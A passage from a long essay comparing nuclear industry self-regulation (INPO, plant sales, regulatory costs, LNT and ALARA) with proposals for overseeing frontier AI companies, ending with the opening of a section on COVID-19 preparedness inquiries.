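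Engineers also got better with practice. Unplanned shutdowns fell most at the plants that started with the most. INPO's pressure on the worst performers should have this effect, but some of the drop would have happened anyway, because a plant that has had a few unusually bad years will usually do better in the next few.

Researchers would normally separate these causes by comparing members with non-members, but every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO. The chemical industry allows a rough version of this comparison, because only some firms joined Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme the industry launched after the 1984 Bhopal gas leak. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American members of the programme had improved their environmental performance more slowly than other firms. Responsible Care at that time had no outside inspectors and no record of expelling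 anyone, so the result is weak evidence about INPO's methods. It does show that an industry can set up a respectable-looking programme that achieves very little.

In an MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) tried to isolate INPO's effect with a computer model. He simulated how information moves between INPO and the utilities, then connected this to an existing model of a single nuclear utility. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output in the simulation. Such a model is useful for working out how shared lessons could improve a plant, but it can't measure how much they did, because the modeller decides in advance how quickly a plant learns from what INPO tells it.

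INPO probably made reactors safer. Its inspectors find specific faults, and owners fix them. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the improvement in safety is due to INPO.

### Plants sold to profit-seeking owners

Peer review might work only while owners have no strong reason to skimp on safety. At first, state regulators generally let reactor owners recover their reasonable costs from customers, so an owner gained little by spending less on safety. When many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell their power at the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

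*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing the change at reactors that were sold with the change at reactors that were not. In an invented example, unsafe events fall from ten a year to six at the sold plants, and from ten to eight at the others. The sold plants improved by two more events than the others, and only that difference is attributed to the sale. This removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a new NRC rule.

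Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved more at the sold plants. They had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that forced a sudden change in power and fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other research found that the sales also raised output by about 10 percentage points, so the plants had fewer problems while running more. She suggests this is because a reactor that is already built is cheap to run, so its owner loses a great deal of money each day it stands idle. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

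Every reactor in the comparison belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so the study shows that the profit motive did not erode safety when both organizations oversaw the plants. Hausman doubts that the result would hold without a regulator able to close unsafe plants. She also warns that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs.

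Taylor and Wolak also warn that when electricity prices spike, an owner who would normally shut down a reactor to investigate a suspicious reading might wait until prices fall in the evening. Electricity in Texas briefly sold for $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour, compared with about $40,000 at a typical price.

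Part of Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor stops earning money. This matters for AI companies because an AI model with a dangerous flaw may keep serving paying customers.

### Start-ups that have not joined

INPO's members have known one another for decades, and until recently it had hardly any new ones. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The pilot's aim was to have reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July.

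Some of the others may still join. Oklo, which Altman backs, hoped to join in 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO said it had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Many of the start-ups are years from selling electricity, and INPO designed its methods for large conventional reactors, so their hesitation doesn't mean they have decided against joining. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thought newcomers who had not seen the benefits of peer review would probably see it as more red tape.

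The start-ups also have fewer reasons to join INPO than the utilities did. The Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorises the pilot reactors, so the NRC's insurance rule gives their owners no incentive to join. Most of the designs are under 100 megawatts, and only reactors of at least that size pay into the Price-Anderson pool. If an accident at a start-up turned the public against nuclear power, an established utility would still suffer, but a start-up with one small reactor and impatient investors has much less to lose.

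The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, which Nieh justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. This reverses the arrangement that worked at Peach Bottom, where industry review supplemented a strong regulator. Critics have long worried about this. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given way to industry pressure.

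### Proposals for AI companies

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) made one of the earlier detailed comparisons in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They used incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to draw four lessons each from nuclear power and aviation, and concluded that voluntary schemes could help govern frontier AI by using the companies' expertise and money. They addressed five of their seven recommendations to industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, which four AI companies founded in 2023 to share research and good practice. The other two were for national regulators, so they did not expect the companies to manage alone. They also had hopes for a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

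David Victor, who discloses that he advises INPO, wants a body much closer to INPO. He argued in the L.A. Times in September 2026 that INPO succeeded because it concentrated on learning about risks and left punishment to others. He would start with a few large companies working in the United States, since they control most of the frontier market, and add others later. He accepts that AI companies, unlike utilities, will not lend their best engineers to a group that inspects competitors, but he thinks enough skilled people worry about AI safety to give the group a permanent staff. That would supply expertise for a while, but permanent staff would not take lessons back to their own companies, as INPO's borrowed inspectors do when they return to their plants.

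A month later the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, applied Rees's phrase to AI companies. He writes that they are hostages of one another because if one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. The utilities McCarthy described had a reason to stop a careless company, because they feared it would ruin the careful ones. In a race, companies instead have a reason to copy the careless one, because it gains customers. Both pressures exist in AI, and peer review is a remedy only for the fear of being ruined by another company's carelessness. Bhardwaj also expects a large accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, which is closer to McCarthy's fear. But a company whose rival has just had an accident could advertise itself as the safe alternative, an option few utilities had in 1979.

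Companies have done more to adopt Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators than any other proposal. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's commitment on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators would have the same access as employees, and could check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Permanent evaluators may notice more than a team that visits for two weeks every two years. However, they do not come from rival companies, and nobody has described a meeting where Altman and Amodei would see the grades each other's companies received. Victor says the scheme lacks the independence it needs.

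Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of AI progress. INPO is a poor precedent for such an agreement. It has sometimes pressed an owner to shut down a plant or delay starting one, but only over safety problems at that plant, and its work probably helped the industry as a whole produce more electricity. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law unless the government permits it. The oil spill commission noted that oil executives would want legal assurances even before cooperating on safety.

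On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and a government agency supervises. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Joining would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States, which would give the body a sanction at least as strong as INPO's link to insurance. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. They warn that a body paid by the companies it tests could lose public trust, as the credit-rating agencies did in the 2008 financial crisis. They also say that access to models currently depends on each company's permission,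 and that the science of testing them is unsettled. Nobody can yet assess a frontier model as confidently as INPO's inspectors can judge whether a reactor is well run.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and reports that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The reported terms leave each company with its own auditor. At INPO, by contrast, one set of inspectors grades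 every plant on the same scale, so a grade of 4 can embarrass a chief executive.

By November Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily to follow them. Anthropic's legal framework would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. Assigned evaluators would be more independent than those a company chooses.

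Critics are unsure how far to trust Anthropic on this. In October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he reports that Amodei now opposes overriding state law broadly and describes his principles as a minimum.

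### Self-regulation without a credible state

The usual objection to these plans is that companies police themselves properly only when they expect the government to impose something worse. Victor, who supports self-regulation, shares this worry. He writes that the American government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president, and that this may be AI's biggest problem. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts how Trump and China's state press both rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

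The oil spill commission gives two examples of what can happen when the state steps back. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities, some of which also ran reactors, persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The same kind of company that submitted to strict peer review of its reactors had been careless with its ash, which had no regulator comparable to the NRC.

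The commission still recommended a body like INPO for offshore oil, to supplement government regulation, and insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group. The oil companies had much the same motive as the utilities of 1979, because one firm's accident had just halted deepwater drilling for all of them. In 2011 the industry created a Center for Offshore Safety, which adopted the idea of peer learning but lacked the independence the commission wanted, because it was set up inside the institute.

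Some of the missing pressure on AI companies could come from insurers, which might refuse to cover a company that kept reviewers out, or from large customers, which might refuse to buy from it. Nuclear insurers have that power because the NRC requires plant owners to buy insurance and the Price-Anderson Act makes them pay for one another's accidents. In most places, an AI company that dislikes its insurer's conditions can go without insurance.

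## Did regulation make nuclear power too expensive?

Many people in the technology industry think American reactors show what happens when nobody limits the cost of licensing, inspection and compulsory insurance. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that civilian nuclear power was held back by the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that nobody should use a new technology until someone has shown it is safe. He called holding it back perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and also argued that slowing AI will cause deaths. Jack Devanney, who designed ships before founding a reactor company, makes the case about regulatory costs at length in his book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, which the writer Jason Crawford brought to a wider technology audience in a 2021 review.

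The argument has four premises:

1. The cost of building American reactors rose steeply after about 1970.
2. Government rules caused most of the rise.
3. The rules bought little extra safety.
4. Similar rules would do the same to AI.

*Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that technology enthusiasts who blog about nuclear power write mainly about over-regulation. Its author learned about the rival explanations, cheap gas and flat electricity demand, from mainstream publications and the energy scholar Vaclav Smil.

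### LNT and ALARA

Much of the criticism concerns how regulators treat small doses of radiation. The average person receives two or three millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert, the unit of radiation dose) a year from natural sources. High doses clearly cause cancer, but below about 100 millisieverts, any extra cases are hard to distinguish from the many cancers with other causes. For these low doses, the linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that the risk stays proportional to the dose all the way down to zero.

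A common estimate is a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. If a leak gives a million people one millisievert each, LNT predicts

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 deaths

It also predicts 50 deaths if 100 million people each receive a hundredth of a millisievert, less than two days' worth of natural radiation. If there is a safe threshold above these doses, the right answer in both cases is zero.

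ALARA, the rule that doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable, builds on this model. Plants must stay under a legal dose limit and then reduce doses further wherever that is reasonable. Devanney and Crawford argue that this leaves no natural point to stop spending. If every dose does harm, an engineer can always find another one to reduce, and what counts as reasonable depends on what the industry can afford. If a company finds a cheaper way to build reactors, the regulator can therefore require further reductions until nuclear power again costs as much as its competitors.

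Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, reply that critics misread ALARA, which tells operators to weigh a lower dose against its cost. The NRC has sometimes put a number on this. For the radioactive gas and liquid that plants release in normal running, it decided in 1975 that owners need not add equipment costing more than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a hundredth of a sievert received by one person, so on the 5 per cent estimate the limit was

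$1,000 / (0.01 × 0.05) = $2 million per death prevented

That is about $12 million in today's money, close to the value US agencies now put on preventing a death. ALARA can therefore limit how far doses must be reduced, though Guerra and Khlaaf accept that some people may treat it as an order to minimise doses at any cost.

Critics have a stronger case against the rules that prevent accidents. The NRC is not allowed to consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires. These rules also account for more of the cost of construction than ALARA does, because they lead to thicker walls, spare pumps and extra paperwork. LNT affects these rules only indirectly, by raising the number of deaths officials expect from a release of radioactive material. Abolishing ALARA alone would probably not make reactors much cheaper to build.

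Scientists still dispute LNT, which may be wrong at low doses but isn't unscientific. Its opponents point out that cells repair damaged DNA and that the evidence of harm at very low doses is weak. Guerra and Khlaaf answer that the main international bodies have reviewed this evidence repeatedly and kept the model because the alternatives lack good human data. In the largest study of nuclear workers, published in 2023 and covering about 310,000 people in France, Britain and the United States, the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray, which for this kind of radiation is about the same as a sievert. For a worker with a career dose of 20 millisieverts, that means an increase of about 1 per cent. An effect this small is hard to separate from the effects of smoking, but it is at least as large as LNT would imply.

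### How fast costs rose

The first premise is correct. Economists usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what one would cost if the builder could finish it in a night and pay no interest. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants. Each time the country doubled its total reactor capacity, the overnight cost per unit of capacity rose by about 115 per cent, or a factor of 2.15. Three doublings at that rate multiply the cost by about ten:

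2.15 × 2.15 × 2.15 = 9.9

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that nuclear costs did not fall when companies repeated any of the four most common plant designs. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Forecasters, however, usually assume that costs will fall by 1 to 10 per cent each time the total built doubles, as builders gain experience.

Plants that were partly built when Three Mile Island melted down did worst. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke reports that their median overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, was 2.8 times that of earlier plants and that they took 2.2 times as long to build. Charts in the version published by AEI, a think tank, show that the slowest took 13 to 17 years and the most expensive cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars.

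The apparent size of the total rise in costs depends on the starting point. Devanney's *Where did the turnkey contracts go* starts with plants that manufacturers sold at a fixed price in the 1960s, only one of which cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money. But those prices may understate the true cost, because the manufacturers were trying to win a new market and lost heavily on the contracts. Costs were also rising before the 1970s. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found an increase of 15 to 20 per cent between March 1967 and March 1968. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 per cent. The other causes included more expensive loans, longer schedules and new safety equipment, so regulation and ordinary economic factors were already raising costs together.

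### Costs in other countries

If American rules caused the rise, reactors elsewhere should have escaped most of it. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. They found much milder increases in many countries, and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* gives the rough pattern after inflation:

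| Country | Change in construction costs from the 1970s |
|---|---|
| United States | More than sextupled |
| France, West Germany, Canada | Roughly doubled |
| Japan | Doubled in the 1970s, then stayed flat for 30 years |

Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, and their paper drew two hostile replies. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that reactors take years to build, so leaving out interest hides much of the real cost. They also disputed the French state auditors' figures, which they said left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Including these costs and interest, they calculated, would raise the total for the French fleet from €73 billion to €106 billion. They noted that South Korea was the only country in the data where costs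 seemed to fall in the modern era. The South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility, and no outsider had audited them.

In the other reply, *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues found that the 2016 paper gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 or 28 in different places. They also cited their own data on 180 reactors, of which more than 97 per cent had gone over budget, by a median of 65 per cent. *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017) answered, correctly, that such critics confuse overruns with trends in actual cost. If one reactor costs $4 billion and the next is budgeted at $2 billion but costs $3 billion, the second is 50 per cent over budget even though costs have fallen.

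The two sides' points of agreement matter more to the over-regulation argument than their dispute does. Koomey and colleagues agree that Three Mile Island raised American costs, partly through new rules. Both sides' figures also show that costs rose in most countries, so American rules cannot be the whole explanation.

France is the most informative comparison. It had a single state utility, standard designs, stable regulation and short construction times, which is most of what American critics ask for. Yet a 2010 study by Arnulf Grubler, who co-wrote the first reply, found that the costs of French reactors rose substantially. Later reactors were larger and more complicated. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite other work showing that French and American costs fell when the same firm built the same model again, so standard designs probably help, but they did not stop the overall rise.

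South Korea and China have gone further in repeating reactor designs. Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* says both have built long runs of mature designs, and that one year's additions included seven reactors of a single Chinese model. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Shangwei Liu and colleagues estimated that Chinese construction costs fell in the 2000s and have stayed roughly flat since. Independent checks are scarce in both countries. In South Korea, investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and the operator had to shut reactors and replace cables. Skipped checks may therefore explain some of South Korea's low costs.

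### Splitting the American rise by cause

Eash-Gates and colleagues made the most careful attempt to divide the rise in cost among its causes. They began with a standard plant whose reactor design stayed the same from 1976 to 1987, and split its cost into 61 items. Their results imply that 72% of the rise in the plant's overnight cost came from indirect costs, such as engineers' offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The other 28% came from direct costs, which are the materials, equipment and labour for the plant itself.

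Rules may have caused more than 28 per cent of the rise, because much of the indirect spending was also a response to rules. In 1988 the Energy Department's cost database listed the causes as new safety requirements, the owners' reactions to them, repeated work, strict quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

To get closer to an answer, the researchers studied one part of the plant, the steel and concrete containment building, between 1976 and 2017. Its direct cost more than doubled. If it rose by $100 million, the shares are roughly these:

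| Cause | Share of the rise |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and other safety staff slowing the work on site | $30 million |
| Redesign, including a much thicker steel shell | $30 million |
| Work slowing for other reasons, such as poor morale | $40 million |

The 30 per cent in the top row is the best-known estimate of what safety rules cost, but it is probably too low for this building. The new shell was part of a design that cools the reactor without pumps in an emergency, so some of the redesign was for safety too. Counting half of the redesign raises the rules' share to 45 per cent, and counting all of it gives 60 per cent. The slower work may also be an indirect result of rules. But the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the whole plant's in 1976 and 1987, so these figures may not hold for the rest of the plant.

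Over the whole period, the amount of steel and concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour fell five to six times as fast as in construction generally. It dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that regulation was a cause. But interviews from the time found that craft workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of bad management. Crews got in one another's way, and missing tools and materials caused more than a quarter of the lost time.

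The two American projects begun since the 1990s, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, both received a combined licence to build and operate before the main construction began. This licensing system was meant to prevent a repeat of the rule changes of the 1970s. Workers there still placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. The owners abandoned Summer after spending $9 billion, and Vogtle cost more than twice its original estimate of $14 billion. The licences caused some delay, because builders needed permission to depart from the approved design, but the builders had also started before the detailed design was finished. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* quotes Jessika Trancik, who led the research, on a "lack of resilience" to changing conditions, of which safety rules are only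 one.

### Demand, gas, interest and local opposition

Slower growth in demand, as well as cost, led American utilities to stop ordering reactors. Forecasters in the early 1970s expected demand for electricity to keep doubling every ten years, as it had since the war, but growth slowed abruptly after the 1973 oil crisis. Andreessen's manifesto recalls President Nixon's call for 1,000 reactors by 2000. A thousand large reactors running 70 per cent of the time would produce about 6,100 billion kilowatt-hours a year, but in 2000 the country generated only about 3,800 billion from all sources. Cheaper nuclear power would have raised demand somewhat, but hardly by enough to use all that electricity.

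Utilities cancelled orders for 120 reactors between 1972 and 1982, according to Reason. Koomey and colleagues report that 40 per cent of all American cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island, so neither the accident nor the rules that followed it can explain those cancellations. By 1988, transhumanist_atom_understander notes, France's reactors were running at 61 per cent of capacity on average, so it also had little reason to build more.

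Natural gas then became the main competitor, because gas plants are cheap and quick to build. After a burst of interest in new plants in the 2000s, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies built only two. Lack of permission didn't stop the other 12, though the cost of meeting the NRC's requirements may have put investors off. Fracking had made gas abundant, and the economists Catherine Hausman and Ryan Kellogg estimated in 2015 that it had cut the American gas price by nearly half. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* calculates that new reactors, at current construction costs, would need a carbon tax of more than $200 a tonne to compete with the most efficient gas plants. The financial crisis of 2008 also stopped the growth in demand for electricity.

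Interest made every delay more expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that it accounted for about 35 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 per cent for those begun in the mid-1970s. Imagine two plants with the same overnight cost of $1 billion:

$1 billion / (1 − 0.35) = $1.5 billion

$1 billion / (1 − 0.65) = $2.9 billion

The later plant costs nearly twice as much, even with the same equipment and number of inspectors. Part of the difference came from the high interest rates of the 1970s and early 1980s, and part from longer construction, which was partly due to regulation.

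Courts and local governments also caused delays. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to review the environmental effects of reactors much more thoroughly, which held up licences for over a year. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area around each plant, which gave local opponents something close to a veto. On Long Island, the county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant, and the utility that had built it for about $6 billion never ran it commercially.

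American utilities also made construction harder by ordering plants from several manufacturers and customising them. Reactors would be difficult to build and run even without a regulator. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the plant must keep cooling it whatever else has failed. The blogger Austin Vernon, who wants lighter rules, points out in *A Nuclear Fission Regulatory Blank Slate* (2025) that a nuclear plant employs about 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, and that the NRC is only part of the reason.

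### How much of the rise to blame on rules

The comparison with other countries gives a rough ceiling. If American costs went from 1 to 6 while French, German and Canadian costs went from 1 to 2, then four-fifths of the American rise was peculiar to the United States:

(6 − 2) / (6 − 1) = 80 per cent

That 80 per cent covers all causes specific to America, including rules, lawsuits, customised designs and poor management. The containment study gives a rough lower bound of 30 per cent. A fair guess is that rules, and companies' reactions to them, caused between a third and two-thirds of the rise in American overnight costs. Confidence in that range should be low, because the lower bound comes from one building and the upper bound comes from countries that also tightened their rules. Rules probably explain less of the end of reactor orders, because falling demand would have stopped many of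 those orders even if prices had not risen.

So the evidence supports only a weaker form of the second premise. Regulation was a major cause of the rise in costs, and may have been the largest, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the rise.

It is even harder to measure how much the rules improved safety, because serious accidents are so rare. France spent far less per reactor and has had no accident as bad as Three Mile Island, which suggests that American owners paid for a lot that did little for safety. Some of the money was clearly wasted. When a new rule came after workers had poured the concrete, the owner paid to build a wall, knock it down and build it again, and the plant ended up no safer than if the rule had come first. The NRC had no effective limit on such changes until the mid-1980s, when it began to require a cost justification for most new demands on existing plants.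 But other demands after Three Mile Island, such as better training and clearer control rooms, addressed faults that had just destroyed a reactor.

The fourth premise, that AI would follow the same path, depends on how the rules raised costs. The worst cost increases came when requirements changed during a decade of construction on borrowed money. Developers train an AI model in months and can often change its safeguards with a software update, so a late rule should require far less rework. But a long wait for approval could hurt them more than it hurt a utility, because a model may be out of date within a year. The reactor figures don't show how much licensing would cost an AI company.

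### The executive orders of 2025

The over-regulation argument is now American policy. In February 2025 President Trump put the NRC and other independent agencies under closer White House supervision. On 23 May he ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to review all its regulations. He also told it to reconsider LNT and ALARA, which he said lack a sound scientific basis, and to consult the Defense and Energy departments about radiation limits. In a companion order he set a target of ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

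The Energy Department's pilot programme lets companies build reactors without first getting an NRC licence. If they later apply for one, the NRC will concentrate on issues the department has not already reviewed. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety orders for these reactors and dropped the ALARA requirement.

Trump's May 2025 order gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and until November 2026 to make them final. Existing rules bind plant owners until a final replacement takes effect. No commercial plant has yet gone from application to operation under the new approach, so there is no evidence yet of how it affects cost or safety.

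Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, object to the content of the orders and how the decisions were made. They say the White House offered no tested alternative to LNT. They think weaker assumptions about radiation would lower estimates of the harm from accidents, so engineers would design fewer barriers against them. They also argue that a regulator has lost much of its independence if it answers to the White House and consults departments that want reactors built quickly. Japan's experience before Fukushima is a reason to take their concern about independence seriously.

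Their defence of the old rules is less convincing. They credit regulation with the industry's good safety record, but peer review and the owners' fear of losing a plant probably contributed too. They rightly say that critics blame ALARA for delays that had many causes, but they don't estimate how much of the delay the rules caused.

They also object to the motive. The administration wants reactors partly to power data centres, and they think the public would bear more radiation risk for the sake of AI, whose benefits they consider unproven. However, growing demand from data centres could remove one of the oldest obstacles to nuclear power. If American companies start building reactors again in the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether looser rules or new customers were the reason.

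### Nuclear power as evidence for restraint

Some people who want to slow AI find hope in the same history. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists about ten valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, genetic modification and geoengineering, whose progress or uptake seems to her drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces against them are weaker than most of her readers think. She only names nuclear energy as an example and gives no figures on its cost or demand.

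AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, examined nuclear power more closely in a set of case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger, which also covered geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The group argues that public opposition and regulation from about 1970 raised the cost of nuclear power directly and also reduced the number of plants, so that engineers lost the practice that would have made later ones cheaper. On this account, restraint reinforces itself, because a technology that a society rarely builds stays expensive and unattractive.

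The American cost data do not fit the second half of this argument well. Costs rose as companies gained practice, even when they repeated a design, so more practice under the same conditions might not have helped. Unaudited figures from China and South Korea suggest that steady building can hold costs down, but this supports the argument only if the figures are right and American utilities could have organised themselves in the same way.

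If reactors stalled because demand slowed and gas was cheap, utilities were declining a bad investment rather than showing restraint, and AI companies with fast-growing revenue are in a different position. On the estimate above, safety rules still account for a substantial part of the cost, so nuclear power is still an example of a technology that caution slowed, which is enough to support Grace's claim. But much of the gap between the 1,000 reactors Nixon wanted and the hundred or so that America got has nothing to do with caution, so people who cite the whole gap as restraint overstate how much there was.

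Better evidence comes from plants that were already finished. Once an owner has paid for a reactor, its construction cost is no longer a reason to leave it idle, and running it is cheap. Austria completed a plant at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum. New York's state government agreed with Shoreham's owner to close that plant before it had sold any significant amount of power. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis, under a phase-out it had sped up after Fukushima. Economics doesn't explain any of these decisions well. In each case a government or its voters, wisely or not, gave up something valuable partly or mainly because they feared an accident.

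These societies could limit their use of nuclear power because they had other ways to get electricity, though the coal and gas they burned instead also did harm. They also acted alone. France kept most of its reactors running while Germany closed its own, and China is now building more.

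## What inquiries into COVID-19 found about warnings and plans

COVID-19, like the reactor accidents, led to official inquiries. They examined how ready countries were to respond, and their findings are the main evidence for the claim that institutions ignore warnings.

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, is the broadest international account. WHO's member states asked for the review in May 2020, and Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired it. The panel received more than 100 submissions and conducted dozens of interviews in eight months, but it could not force governments to hand over documents.

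### The first weeks of 2020

On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from three sources. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about it, an online monitoring service picked up a news story, and WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin from the city. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people, but WHO's emergency committee split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, when WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

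The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, so WHO declared one about eight days late. Governments lost more time. Most took no concerted action until March, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It said they delayed because many didn't grasp the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting to see what happened seemed less burdensome than acting.

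Waiting was harmful because cases multiplied quickly. WHO knew of about 37,000 cases outside China by 11 March, when it first called COVID-19 a pandemic. Growth from 98 cases to 37,000 takes between eight and nine doublings, or one about every five days. Some of that growth came from wider testing, but at that pace cases nearly triple during a week's delay.

The Panel admitted that it was judging with hindsight. It reviewed 28 countries, chosen to include the lowest, highest and middling death rates. This gives it an advantage over the nuclear inquiries, which mostly studied failures. It found that countries that acted early did much better than those that waited. But its reviewers knew each country's death rate before they judged its response, which may have made leaders in the successful countries look more decisive than they were.

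### Britain's plan for influenza

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, is slower and more detailed than the Independent Panel, and unlike the Panel it can compel witnesses to testify. Its *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024) was the first of ten planned reports. The seventh, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), came out on 19 November 2026, and the last is due by summer 2027.

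Hallett's first report concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it focused on treating the sick and coping with the dead. It gave little attention to mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine, which might have slowed a coronavirus. Officials had considered other new diseases but expected any outbreaks to be small. The 2017 public risk register put the worst likely outbreak of such a disease at several thousand cases and about 100 deaths.

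Influenza was a sensible disease to plan for. In *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues cite modelling in which pandemic influenza is still the greatest threat, with expected yearly losses about double those from new coronaviruses. The mistake was to plan for only one kind of virus. Sharma and colleagues warn that preparing only for another coronavirus now could repeat that mistake, since influenza pandemics tend to hit younger people harder than COVID-19 did.

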